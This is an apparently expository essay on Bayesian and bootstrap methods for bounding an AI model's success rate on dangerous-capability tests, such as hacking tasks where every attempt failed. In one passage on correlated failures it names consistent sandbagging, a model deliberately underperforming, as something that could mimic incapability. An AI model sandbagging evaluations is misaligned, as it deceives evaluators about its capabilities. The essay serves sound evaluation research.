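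Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the prediction problem for an assessor who gives probabilities for any number of ranges. The worst prior always concentrates each range's probability at one point. In one example, they take the probabilities of three ranges from the uniform prior and ask for 99% confidence that the software will handle its next 46 demands. This requires 4,602 failure-free demands under the complete uniform prior, but 46,861 under the worst prior that agrees with it on the three ranges.

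So most of the apparent strength of the uniform prior came from its shape inside the ranges. The same is true for the hacking task. An evaluator who accepts only the uniform prior's 10% chance that the success rate is below 10% gets a worst-case bound of 46% after ten failures. If they also accept the prior's probabilities for rates below 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%, the bound falls to 33%. They get 23.8% only if they accept the whole curve. Salako and Muhammad show that the worst case converges to the ordinary Bayesian answer as the ranges become narrower.

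### When more failures lower the confidence

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent. Salako and Zhao allow for doubt about this by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure of the software follows another. The worst case combines a failure rate just above the claimed bound b with perfect correlation, so that either every run fails or none does. A clean record of any length then has probability 1 − b, but if failures are independent with rate e, its probability shrinks as the record grows. A long enough clean record therefore favours the worst case over independent failures.

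If we keep θ = 90%, e = 1% and b = 5% for the hacking task and add a 1% prior probability that attempts are positively correlated, the worst-case confidence peaks at 97.4% after about 70 failures. It then falls to 82% after 300 and 38% after 500. In Salako and Zhao's example with 100,000 clean tests, a doubt of 0.35% raises the 99% bound from 0.0047% to 10%.

The confidence does not collapse if the assessor can put θ on a rate of exactly zero, because a rate of zero always produces a clean record, however long. In the hacking example, the confidence would level off at 99.0%. This is another use for the lump of prior probability from the previous section, but it needs the same justification here.

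Ordinary problems can cause perfect correlation between runs. Salako and Zhao mention a fault in the procedure that decides whether a run failed. In an AI test, a scoring script that never records a success, a broken tool, or consistent sandbagging would each produce the same record as an incapable model. Running the test longer can't rule these out. A positive control can rule out the first two, because a reference model's successes show that the scoring and the tools work.

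Confidence can also fall when attempts are independent but the tasks differ. Suppose the evaluators are 90% confident that all 12 rates in the running example are at most 1%, and they want to claim that none exceeds 5%. If every rate is 1%, the probability of 120 failures is 30%. If one rate is just above 5% and the other eleven are zero, that probability is 60%. The 120 failures therefore lower the worst-case confidence in the claim from 90% to 82%. The evaluators could avoid this if they could justify 90% confidence that all rates are at most some lower value. With 0.1%, for example, the same failures raise the worst-case confidence to 93%. Otherwise they have to make some assumption about how the rates are related, as in a hierarchical model.

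### Imprecise probability and language models

Conservative inference reports only the unfavourable end of the range. Imprecise probability, a broader approach, also represents uncertainty about the prior as a set of distributions but usually reports both ends. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach to events that an underwater repair robot has never experienced, such as a catastrophic failure. For the hacking task with θ = 90% and e = 1%, the expected success rate after ten failures would lie between zero and 1.4%.

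The set can also consist of standard priors. *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) uses a proposal by the statistician Peter Walley for analysts with almost no prior information. For a single success rate, the set contains every beta prior whose two parameters sum to a fixed number s, so the prior mean can be anything between 0 and 1. After n failures and no successes, the posterior mean lies between 0 and s/(n + s), and the highest 95% bound is that of a Beta(s, n) distribution.

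For s = 1 and ten failures, this bound equals the confidence bound of 25.9%. It rises to 36% for s = 2 and 68% for s = 10. Troffaes and colleagues consider values from 1 to 10 reasonable for failures of redundant components, although engineers using their method can also restrict the prior means. Without such restrictions, the choice of s matters as much as the choice of a single prior did.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces HIP-LLM, which divides a model's work into domains, such as coding and reading, and each domain into subdomains. It partially pools the subdomains within a domain through a shared beta distribution and treats different domains as independent. The hyperprior has four parameters, and the assessor gives a range for each one instead of a single value.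 HIP-LLM computes the posterior for many combinations of values from these ranges (160 per domain in the experiments), weights the subdomains by how often users need them, and reports the outer limits of the results.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on two coding and two reading benchmarks, where success rates ranged from 42% to 91%. They measured the methods' accuracy separately, on simulated data with a known overall success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 simulated answers and the correct usage weights, HIP-LLM's 90% interval was 6.5 percentage points wide, compared with 5.8 for separate uniform priors and 5.5 for *HiBayES*. With 19,000 answers, all three intervals were between 1.8 and 1.9 points wide.

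The large-sample figures need some caution, because two of the three HIP-LLM results list medians outside their own 90% intervals, which is impossible. But the general pattern matches theory, in that allowing for a whole set of priors loosens the bounds only slightly when there are hundreds of successes.

A zero-success record would be a much harder test, and these experiments do not include one. Under their default settings, the expected average success rate is 92% for some hyperpriors and 8% for others. If every attempt in a suite failed, the upper bound would depend heavily on how wide a range of hyperpriors was allowed. Even in a smaller set, where both parameters of a beta prior can be anything from 1 to 3, the 95% upper bound after ten failures ranges from 20.6% to 41.0%.

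### Worst cases compared with a list of named priors

A simpler way to show how much the prior matters is to report the bound under several well-known priors, as the previous section did. For ten failures, the bounds under Kerman's, Jeffreys' and the uniform prior range from 13.7% to 23.8%. This takes a few lines of code and requires no θ.

Troffaes and colleagues compare priors for a system with four redundant components. Of 36 recorded failure events, 35 involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. The expected share of events in which all four components fail is 0.1% under a prior built around engineers' estimates, about 1.3% under Jeffreys' prior, and 2.5% under the uniform prior. They call this variation "somewhat alarming" and use it to argue for using sets of priors.

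The range of bounds in a list depends on which priors its compiler chose, and a reasonable reader's prior may give a bound outside that range. Someone who is 50% confident that the rate is at most 1%, and can defend nothing more, has a worst-case bound of 26.3%, which is higher than the bounds from all three named priors. That bound covers every prior consistent with the 50% statement, so a critic has to dispute the statement.

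Critics of worst-case priors usually object that nobody believes them. No evaluator thinks that a model's success rate is either exactly 1% or just over 5%. Salako and Muhammad reply that the stated constraints describe the assessor's beliefs, while the two-point prior describes a possibility that those constraints fail to exclude. This is a good answer when the reader wants a guarantee. It is less convincing when overcaution also does harm, because the worst-case analysis does not measure how plausible the worst case is.

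The dependence on θ is a more serious problem. In the main example, the assessor already had 90 of the 93.1 percentage points of confidence before the test. Conservative inference still needs prior evidence, and Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that assessors need better ways to turn evidence into even these partial statements. The advantage of conservative inference is that this dependence is easy to see. A reader who would start from 50% instead of 90% can put that number into the formula and get 60%, whereas few readers could tell what a Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior assumes about rates near zero.

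Evaluators can make this easier by publishing the worst-case bound for several values of θ, as in the table above, next to the confidence bound. For ten failures, the worst-case bounds in the table range from 8.1% to 40.8%, extending well below and above the bounds from the three named priors. The wider range is less convenient for a safety case, but it better reflects how much uncertainty remains after ten failures.

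## Pooling across tasks with a hierarchical model

A hierarchical model assumes, unlike the worst-case analysis, that the success rates of the twelve tasks are draws from one population distribution. Failures at one task are then evidence about the others, and this evidence is stronger when the rates vary less between tasks. However, a record with no successes gives little information about how much they vary.

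### Counts, rates and population

The hierarchical beta-binomial model has three layers. The number of successes in n attempts at a task is binomial, with that task's own success rate. The success rates of all the tasks follow one Beta(a, b) distribution, the population distribution. A hyperprior describes what the evaluator believes about a and b before the test. The evaluator chose a and b in the single-task analysis, but here estimates them using every task's results. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) uses this model to put error bars on a score averaged over many tasks.

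Two combinations of a and b are easier to interpret than the parameters themselves. The population average, m = a/(a + b), is the chance that one attempt at a newly drawn task succeeds. The within-task correlation, ρ = 1/(a + b + 1), measures how strongly attempts at the same task resemble each other. All tasks have nearly the same success rate when ρ is close to 0, but as ρ approaches 1, the model solves each task either almost always or almost never, so the other nine attempts at a task almost always have the same result as the first.

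To learn about a and b, the analyst averages over the unknown rates. The averaging has an exact solution, which Gelman, Carlin and colleagues (2003), in *Solutions to some exercises from Bayesian Data Analysis, first edition*, use for a textbook example on tumours in rats. For a task with y successes in n attempts, the probability of the result is proportional to

[a(a + 1)…(a + y − 1)] × [b(b + 1)…(b + n − y − 1)] / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)…(a + b + n − 1)].

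The likelihood of a and b is the product of these terms over all tasks. When y is zero, the first bracket drops out, and the chance that all n attempts at one task fail is

[b(b + 1)…(b + n − 1)] / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)…(a + b + n − 1)].

The running example has twelve such tasks with n = 10, so its likelihood is the twelfth power of this expression.

If a and b were known, the posterior for one task would be Beta(a + y, b + n − y). Its mean is

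(a + y)/(a + b + n) = w × m + (1 − w) × y/n, where w = (a + b)/(a + b + n).

In this shrinkage formula, the estimate lies between the population average and the task's own success frequency, and w is the weight on the population average. For a population with an average of 5% and a within-task correlation of 0.1, a = 0.45 and b = 8.55. With ten attempts per task, w is 9/19, or 47%. A task with three successes then has an estimated rate of 18.2% instead of 30%, and a task with ten failures has 2.4% instead of zero. At a correlation of 0.5, w falls to 9%, because when tasks differ this much, results on one give little information about another.

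The formula treats the tasks as exchangeable. According to Gelman and colleagues, this is the only option when the analyst knows nothing about the tasks except their results. An evaluator usually knows more, such as how long each task takes a skilled human, and the model should then include that information.

### Normal effects on the log-odds scale

The usual way to include it is to work with log-odds. The log-odds of a rate p are ln[p/(1 − p)], which can take any real value. In this version, the tasks' log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Luettgau and colleagues built *HiBayES* on the log-odds scale, which lets evaluators add terms for the model, the prompt or the subject area as in an ordinary regression. Averaging over rates no longer has an exact solution, so software has to do it numerically.

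The two population distributions behave differently near zero, where most of the posterior lies after a record with no successes. A beta density is proportional to p^(a − 1) there, so if a is below 1, it rises without limit as p approaches zero. A normal distribution on the log-odds scale gives a density for p that falls to zero there for any μ and τ.

A Beta(0.2, 20.7) population and a log-odds population with a standard deviation of 2 can both have a median rate of 0.1%, with about 1% of tasks above 10%. But in the beta population one task in eight has a rate below one in a million, compared with about one in 3,600 in the log-odds population. The beta population therefore fits a suite in which some tasks are practically impossible for the model, while the log-odds population fits one in which an attacker with enough attempts would eventually succeed at nearly every task. We can't tell from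 the test which population is right, because the record of 120 failures has a probability of 38% under the beta population and 55% under the log-odds population.

### What 120 failures leave undecided

The same difficulty affects a more important question, whether the population contains tasks that the model solves easily. If the model has a 0.2% success rate on every task in the population, it will fail all 120 attempts 78.6% of the time. If it always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the rest, the evaluators will sample none of the solvable tasks, and so record 120 failures, 78.5% of the time. The record is about equally likely in both cases, although the average success rate is ten times higher in the second, where someone who can choose the task is certain to succeed instead of having a 0.2% chance per attempt.

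More attempts at the same twelve tasks would help separate these two populations, but further failures would favour the one with the dangerous tasks, which may be the opposite of what evaluators hope. If they made 100 attempts at each task and all 1,200 failed, that record would have a probability of 9% under the first population and still 78.5% under the second.

In the beta-binomial model, the within-task correlation ρ describes where a population lies between these extremes. For small m, ten attempts at one task carry as much information about m as

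1 + (a + b) × [1/(a + b + 1) + 1/(a + b + 2) + … + 1/(a + b + 9)]

attempts at ten different tasks. The table gives this effective number and the 95% upper confidence bound on the population average that would follow if the evaluators knew ρ and had drawn the twelve tasks at random.

| Within-task correlation | Effective attempts per task | Effective attempts in total | Bound on the population average |
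|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 120 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 84 | 3.5% |
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 65 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 35 | 8.3% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 20 | 14.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 22.1% |

The bounds at the two ends, 2.5% and 22.1%, differ by a factor of nine and match those the first section gave for complete pooling and for a new task. An analyst would normally estimate ρ from how successes cluster in particular tasks, but there are no successes here, so the hyperprior determines where the bound falls between those two values.

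The data can still appear informative about ρ. Under a uniform prior on the population average m, the record is 9.3 times as probable with a correlation of one as with a correlation of zero (1/13 versus 1/121). Software would report this as evidence that the tasks differ greatly, but it comes from the prior on m, which gives an average success rate of 30% the same density as one of 1%. If the average really were 30%, only a very high correlation could explain 120 failures. With a Beta(1, 19) prior on m, which favors low averages, the ratio falls to 4.5, and it approaches 1 as the prior mean approaches zero.

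*The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) describes the general problem. In some models, a family of parameter values fits the data about equally well, and the prior over that family keeps influencing the posterior no matter how much data is collected.

### Estimating the population from the same zeros

An analyst can try to avoid a hyperprior by using empirical Bayes, which estimates a and b from the data, usually by maximum likelihood, and then treats the estimates as known. This often works well with many groups and mixed results, but it fails completely when the record contains no successes.

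The likelihood of 120 failures is less than 1 for any a above zero, and it keeps rising toward 1 as a shrinks toward zero with b fixed. Maximum likelihood therefore drives the estimated population average to zero. The estimated population then contains only tasks that the model can never solve, so the "95% bound" is zero for each tested task, for any new task and for the average.

This bound would be wrong in ordinary circumstances. A model with a 1% success rate on every task would produce the same record 30% of the time, and a model that always solves one task in ten would produce it 28% of the time. In both cases, the empirical Bayes estimate would be that the model has no ability at all. The method uses the zeros twice, first to estimate that the population contains no successes and then to confirm this for each task, and it ignores the uncertainty in the first step.

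Fitting the average and variance of the observed frequencies instead of maximising the likelihood doesn't help, since both are zero and no beta distribution with positive parameters matches them. Vaurio proposed a method of this kind in 1987 for estimating failure rates of nuclear plant components. In *Two-stage Bayesian models*, Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003) praise its simplicity but note that it can't be applied if no plant has recorded a failure.

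So a finite set of all-zero results needs either a hyperprior or an estimate of the population from other data. The remaining question is which hyperpriors give a usable answer.

### Vague hyperpriors that give no answer

Analysts often choose a hyperprior meant to be vague. Many such hyperpriors are improper, meaning the area under them is infinite, as it is for the Haldane prior. An improper hyperprior gives a usable, or proper, posterior only if its product with the likelihood has a finite area, which depends on the data.

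The textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* uses a prior density proportional to (a + b)^(−5/2) in its rat tumour example. In terms of m and a + b, this prior is uniform in m and proportional to (a + b)^(−3/2). Its integral is infinite near a + b = 0, where every task has a rate of either 0 or 1. Gelman and colleagues show that a task with at least one success and one failure removes the problem, because it rules out such a population. If every task has only failures, the likelihood approaches a positive constant as a + b approaches zero, so the integral of the prior times the likelihood is also infinite and there is no posterior.

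In the running example, the textbook hyperprior gives no bound because none of the 120 attempts succeeded. One success would have been enough to make it usable.

Switching to another improper prior on a + b doesn't solve this. *Data-dependent Posterior Propriety of Bayesian Beta-Binomial-Logit Model* (2015) proves that when every group has only successes or only failures, any improper hyperprior on the parameter that plays the role of a + b gives an improper posterior, provided that parameter is independent of the population average under the hyperprior. A uniform prior on ln(a + b) is worse because it also has infinite area at large values of a + b, which no finite data set can remove. On the log-odds scale, a flat prior on the mean μ fails for the same reason maximum likelihood failed. As μ falls toward minus infinity, the probability of the observed record approaches 1, so the area on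 that side is infinite.

Software can hide the problem because a program that uses a finite grid, or cuts off the hyperprior at some very small value of a + b, will return numbers that look normal. With the textbook hyperprior, moving the cut-off closer to zero pushes nearly all the posterior toward a correlation of one. The 95% bound on the population average then approaches 20.6%, while the bound on each tested task approaches zero. An analyst who never checked the cut-off could report either bound as a finding.

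### Vague hyperpriors that give a strong answer

A proper hyperprior always gives a proper posterior, but a very wide one can imply much stronger assumptions than its user intends. Longjohn and colleagues give a and b independent exponential distributions, each with a mean of 10,000, to allow for many plausible values. This may be reasonable for their data, because image benchmarks have large test sets with many successes and failures, which can pull a and b toward smaller values.

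For the twelve hacking tasks, the same hyperprior results in nearly complete pooling. It makes the population average uniform, as one might want, but gives a 95% prior probability that a + b exceeds 3,500, which implies a within-task correlation below 0.03%. The evaluators would have assumed, before running anything, that all tasks have almost exactly the same rate. The 95% credible bounds on the average rate, the rate for a tested task and the rate for a new task are all about 2.5%.

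Wide priors on the log-odds scale cause a different error. Suppose for simplicity that all tasks share one rate (τ = 0) and that its log-odds have a normal prior centred on zero. After 120 failures, the 95% credible bound is about 0.5% if the prior's standard deviation is 10, and about 0.001% if it is 100. The vaguer prior lowers the bound by a factor of several hundred because most of its probability on negative log-odds lies at rates too small for any test to detect.

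*Prior distributions*, from a textbook on the BUGS software for Bayesian analysis (The BUGS Book), recommends a much narrower prior when there is very little information. This prior is normal on the log-odds scale with a variance of about 2.7, which makes it close to a uniform prior on the rate itself. It gives a bound of 3.3% in the same example.

The BUGS Book also advises analysts to think in advance about how much groups vary, and to use fairly informative priors for that variation on a scale whose magnitude they understand. ρ is such a scale for a suite of tasks, since an evaluator can picture what it means for nine more attempts at a task to count as two, whereas few people can picture what an exponential distribution with a mean of 10,000 implies about hacking tasks.

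The statistician Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote *Bayesian Data Analysis*, has also become less happy with noninformative priors. In *You won’t believe these stunning transformations* (2015), he answers a reader's question about the rat tumour hyperprior by saying he now thinks it is better to specify weak prior information than none. He adds that with few groups, flat priors can leave the variation between groups so uncertain that the model pools too little.

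### The twelve tasks under two defensible hyperpriors

The first hyperprior puts independent uniform distributions on the population average and the within-task correlation. It is proper and easy to state, and it treats a suite of near-identical tasks and a suite of all-or-nothing tasks as equally plausible. An evaluator who knows nothing about how the tasks are related could defend it.

The second, suggested by Gelman and colleagues, keeps the textbook hyperprior but requires a and b to be at least 1. This removes the region near a + b = 0 and makes the hyperprior proper. They justify it by noting that values near zero make little sense for rat tumours. An evaluator could defend it for a suite in which every task tests the same skill at about the same difficulty.

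| Quantity | Uniform average and correlation | Textbook hyperprior with a, b ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% credible bound on the population average | about 13% | about 3.5% |
| 95% credible bound on the rate at a new task | about 22% | about 4% |
| 95% credible bound on the rate at one tested task | about 0.6% | about 3.5% |
| Chance that one attempt at a new task succeeds | 4.1% | 1.3% |

The first hyperprior gives a much looser bound on the average and on a new task. Under it, the test raises the probability that the correlation exceeds 0.5 from 50% to 73%, for the reason given earlier. At correlations that high, the twelve tasks count as only 12 to 35 attempts.

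For a tested task the order reverses, and the first hyperprior gives a bound of 0.6%, lower than the 2.4% from complete pooling under a uniform prior. If tasks are mostly all-or-nothing, ten failures are strong evidence that this task is one of the impossible ones. The zeros shift the posterior for a toward small values, often below 0.05, and a beta prior with such a small a is close to the Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior that made a single-task analyst almost certain of inability. Fitting the hierarchical model produces a similar prior without the analyst choosing it, and a reader who sees only the final bound will not notice.

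This makes 0.6% a poor number to put in a safety case. It depends on the assumption that a capable model would succeed at a solvable task nearly every time, which would be false for an agent that succeeds one time in twenty because the task requires some luck. The confidence bound for the same task, which doesn't depend on any assumption about the other eleven tasks, is still 25.9%.

The second hyperprior has the opposite weakness. Because a is at least 1, the correlation ρ must be smaller than the population average m. If the average is 2%, ρ is below 2%, and the AI model cannot solve one group of tasks reliably while failing at the rest. The hyperprior therefore rules out the populations that evaluators should worry about most before any task is attempted. This is harmless for rat tumours, since no strain of laboratory rat is likely to develop tumours in every animal or in none, but an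 AI model may well succeed at one exploit every time and never at another.

Neither hyperprior is more cautious on every question, so evaluators can't just choose the cautious one. They could report both columns, which would show that the bound for a new task ranges from 4% to 22% on the same evidence. The highest rate among the tasks is the one that matters to an attacker, and its bound needs separate treatment.

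### Nuclear plants and clinical trials

Reliability engineers have used nearly the same model for about forty years. A nuclear plant may run for years without a failure of some type of pump, so analysts also use records from other plants. In their two-stage Bayesian analysis, each plant has its own failure rate, drawn from a gamma or lognormal distribution that all the plants share, and the parameters of that distribution have a hyperprior. Plants correspond to tasks and running hours to attempts, but the counts are Poisson instead of binomial because failures happen over running time.

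Bunea and colleagues reviewed this method for ZEDB, the main German database of nuclear plant reliability, and recalculated several of its results. They found the basic structure valid, and the remaining disagreement came mostly from the hyperprior. As running time grows, analysts learn each observed plant's rate almost exactly, but they must still infer the population from the same number of plants. With around ten plants, the data never overwhelm the hyperprior, however long the plants run. The same is true with twelve tasks, however many times each is attempted.

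Their comparisons also show that the hyperprior's influence grows quickly as failures become rare. With a lognormal population, they tried four hyperpriors from versions of Jeffreys' rule, all meant to add no information. On a data set with 12 plants and 18 failures, the highest and lowest 95% points for the plant of interest differed by 20%. On a data set with three plants and one failure, they differed by a factor of 3.2. A gamma population with another hyperprior, also intended to be noninformative, gave a 95% point 2.7 times higher still.

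The engineers also met the cut-off problem, because their software had to restrict the gamma parameters to a finite range. Earlier work they cite found that the choice of range could change the median and the 95% point by up to a factor of five. They prefer the lognormal population because the likelihood for its parameters has a clear peak when there are enough failures, so any range that includes the peak gives about the same answer. On the three-plant data set there was no such peak, and the likelihood was concentrated where all plants have the same rate. Switching distributions therefore doesn't solve the problem when no failures have been observed. Their main recommendation is that the analyst must be able to defend the hyperprior, since the data may never correct it.

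Medical statisticians face the problem when they combine clinical trials of a rare side effect, many of which have recorded no cases. Vázquez, Moreno and colleagues (2016) review the standard methods in *Bayesian robustness in meta-analysis for studies with zero responses*. The usual model treats each trial's result as normally distributed, and earlier work had found that it can perform very poorly with rare events. Its log-odds version does not always reflect the real uncertainty when proportions are small. The paper also cites a simulation study that compared several vague priors and found that, with few trials, the choice of prior could cause "a marked variation in results".

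Their own model gives each trial's rate and the pooled rate a Jeffreys prior, then describes how strongly each trial's rate is correlated with the pooled rate. This separates how the trials are related from how large the rates are. As with the sets of priors in the previous section, the analyst reports the lowest and highest results over a whole class of priors, here for the correlation. Earlier reviews had usually tried no more than ten priors from a list.

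For the twelve hacking tasks, the upper bound on the pooled rate depends heavily on how strongly the tasks' rates are correlated with the pooled rate. If the correlation is perfect, the 120 failures count as failures at a single task and the 95% credible bound is 1.6%. If the tasks' rates are independent of the pooled rate, the failures carry no information about it and the bound stays at the prior's 99.4%. Vázquez and colleagues favour priors that penalise independence, because trials of one treatment for one disease should have something in common.

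The argument is weaker for hacking tasks, which may have little in common except the name. To justify a narrower range than Vázquez and colleagues would report for such a suite, evaluators need evidence about the correlation, for example from tests in which AI models sometimes succeeded.

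## What hierarchical models have shown on AI test data

Researchers have fitted hierarchical models to AI test results that include successes. These fits give some idea of how strongly attempts at the same task resemble each other, which the 120 failed hacking attempts could not show. However, most of these studies check how well a model predicts average success, rather than whether an upper bound holds when every attempt has failed.

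### Repeated attempts at one task usually agree

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate *HiBayES* on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 multi-step tasks at three levels of difficulty. They ran o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview, planning ten runs per task, and varied how much o1 and o3-mini reasoned before answering. This produced 11,650 results. On most tasks, the runs either all succeeded or all failed.

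They then compared two statistical models of these results. Both include effects for the AI model, the difficulty level, the reasoning effort and the individual task, and one adds a beta-binomial layer, which lets each AI model's success rate on each task vary around the value these effects predict. The model with this layer did better on WAIC, an estimate of how well a model will predict new data. So the results of repeated runs of the same AI model on the same task were more alike than the task's general difficulty can explain.

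This model's prior on a + b is exponential with a mean of 10. It implies a median within-task correlation of 0.13 and only a 10% chance that the correlation exceeds 0.5. For the twelve hacking tasks, this prior would largely determine the bound.

METR, a research non-profit, tests AI models on software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. If runs were independent and success depended only on the AI model and the length of the task, the runs would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs. The actual share was 83%.

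Part of this gap exists because two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian therefore estimate each task's difficulty from its length, its family of similar tasks and the test results. They also add a beta-binomial layer, with the within-task correlation as a parameter, because runs on the same task still resemble each other after the model accounts for difficulty. The layer reduces the weight of AI-task pairs with many runs, since later runs mostly repeat the earlier results.

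Correlation between runs at the same task makes unanimous results much more common. If an AI model succeeds in half of its attempts at some type of task, ten independent runs at one task will all succeed or all fail 0.2% of the time. With a within-task correlation of 0.5 in a beta-binomial model, this will happen 35% of the time.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this resemblance as the intraclass correlation, which clinical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree. On GAIA, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across AI models. The estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 trials on structured tasks and after at least 32 on complex reasoning tasks.

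If the hacking tasks were a random draw from a population with a correlation in this range, the 95% confidence bound on the population average would be between 5.7% and 13.9%, a narrower range than the earlier 2.5% to 22.1%.

But a correlation measured on GAIA may not apply to a suite where every attempt fails, because it depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose an AI model always solves half the tasks in a suite and has a 0.1% success rate on each of the others. The within-task correlation is almost 1 across the whole suite but zero among the hard tasks, which all have the same success rate. A suite with no successes may consist only of such hard tasks, so evaluators would need the correlation among tasks of similar difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's parameter comes closer to this, although they assume one value for all AI models and tasks.

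### Hierarchical models and the bootstrap

The usual alternative to a hierarchical model is the bootstrap. The analyst repeatedly resamples the observed data with replacement and recalculates the score each time. The spread of these scores indicates the uncertainty. Resampling individual attempts would treat ten attempts at one task as independent evidence. The cluster bootstrap in *Position* (2025) avoids this by resampling whole tasks with all their attempts. For agents that operate a computer, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples the environment settings and the attempts within each task.

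*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compares naive confidence intervals, a bootstrap that draws individual items, a cluster bootstrap and the hierarchical models in *HiBayES*. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning effort helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap.

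This is useful for evaluators who can do only a few runs, but a stable estimate can still be inaccurate. A strong prior also makes estimates stable, because it keeps them near the same value however much data there is. For a record with no successes, the most stable method would be to report the prior's own bound and ignore the test.

The paper also reports that methods which ignore the hierarchy give biased estimates of performance. Some of these differences arise because the methods estimate different quantities. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. Averaging over all questions gives about 78%, because most questions are about reasoning. Their hierarchical estimate of overall performance is about 66%, midway between the two domain estimates. Averaging the two domain scores would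 give nearly the same number, but not its uncertainty.

With this much data, pooling also changed few conclusions. When Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, they found the same two differences with ordinary t-tests as with the hierarchical model. Pooling matters more when one task has few questions. In a three-task example from Longjohn and colleagues, the bootstrap interval for the difference between two AI models runs from −5.9 to 1.0 percentage points. Because the interval includes zero, the bootstrap fails to detect a real difference. Their hierarchical model uses prior information about the tasks to reduce the noise from the smallest task.

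When every attempt has failed, the bootstrap gives no useful bound, because every resample of 120 failures is also 120 failures and the upper bound is zero. For clustered data, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding an invented cluster before resampling. For the hacking suite, this could be a thirteenth task with some successes. If that task has one success in ten attempts, the 95% upper bound on the average rate is 2.3%, and if it has five, the bound is 11.5%. The invented task acts as a prior, so the evaluator has to justify it like any other prior.

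Nguyen and Fithian tested their models by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, predicting the results in each group from the other four, and scoring the predictions on 12 measures. Both of their new models did better on all 12 than a simpler model that METR had tried.

However, such scores barely change when a model misjudges the probability of a rare success. One of them, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which is 0 or 1. If the true success rate is 1%, predicting zero instead of 1% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001, but an upper bound of zero would be wrong. The new models also improved most consistently at probability cut-offs above 40%, whereas a safety case for a dangerous task may depend on the difference between 1% and 5%.

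### A biology trial with five pooled tasks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used partial pooling to set an upper bound, though on a different quantity. The eight-week study, run in 2025, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

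Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks after the trial. It partially pools the effect of language models across tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. For the core tasks, it gives a ratio of 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). The estimate rose above 1 because the hierarchical model also uses results from the individual tasks, and the group with language models had higher success rates in four of the five. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without.

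Pooling raised the lower end of the interval from 0.24 to 0.69 but lowered the upper end only from 2.62 to 2.35. For a new task of the same kind, the model gives a ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues conclude that the trial likely rules out an effect larger than 2.62-fold on a typical task.

This analysis used pooling to put an upper bound on a dangerous capability, but with only five tasks, the bound for a new task also depends on the prior for how much the effect varies between tasks. Hong and colleagues' other models gave similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks. The trial also had successes in both groups. If there had been none, the data would contain almost no information about the ratio.

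They also learned from failed attempts by dividing four of the tasks into 22 steps and recording how far each participant got. The group with language models had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps, and a further Bayesian model gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that language models helped people advance. Evaluators could use the same method on failed hacking attempts to distinguish an agent that finds the vulnerability every time but fails at the last step from one that never gets started, even if both fail all ten attempts.

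### Success rates near zero

An attacker may make many attempts, so evaluators often want to know pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts at a random task. It depends on the whole population of success rates, especially those near zero. The average success rate is 1% in each column of the table.

| Attempts per task | Every task at 1% | Beta(1, 99) population | Beta(0.1, 9.9) population |
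|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99% | 50% |

The Beta(0.1, 9.9) population has many more tasks with success rates close to zero, offset by a few that the AI model solves fairly often. More attempts help less in this population because most go to nearly impossible tasks. Ten attempts per task barely distinguish the two beta populations. The record of 120 failures has a 32% probability under Beta(1, 99) and a 42% probability under Beta(0.1, 9.9), but the predictions for 100 attempts differ by more than a factor of two.

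Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this to explain why failure rates often fall much more slowly across a set of tasks than on any single task. On a single task, the chance that k attempts all fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. Across tasks, earlier studies had found that the negative logarithm of pass@k often shrinks as a power law. This quantity is close to the share of tasks still unsolved once that share is small.

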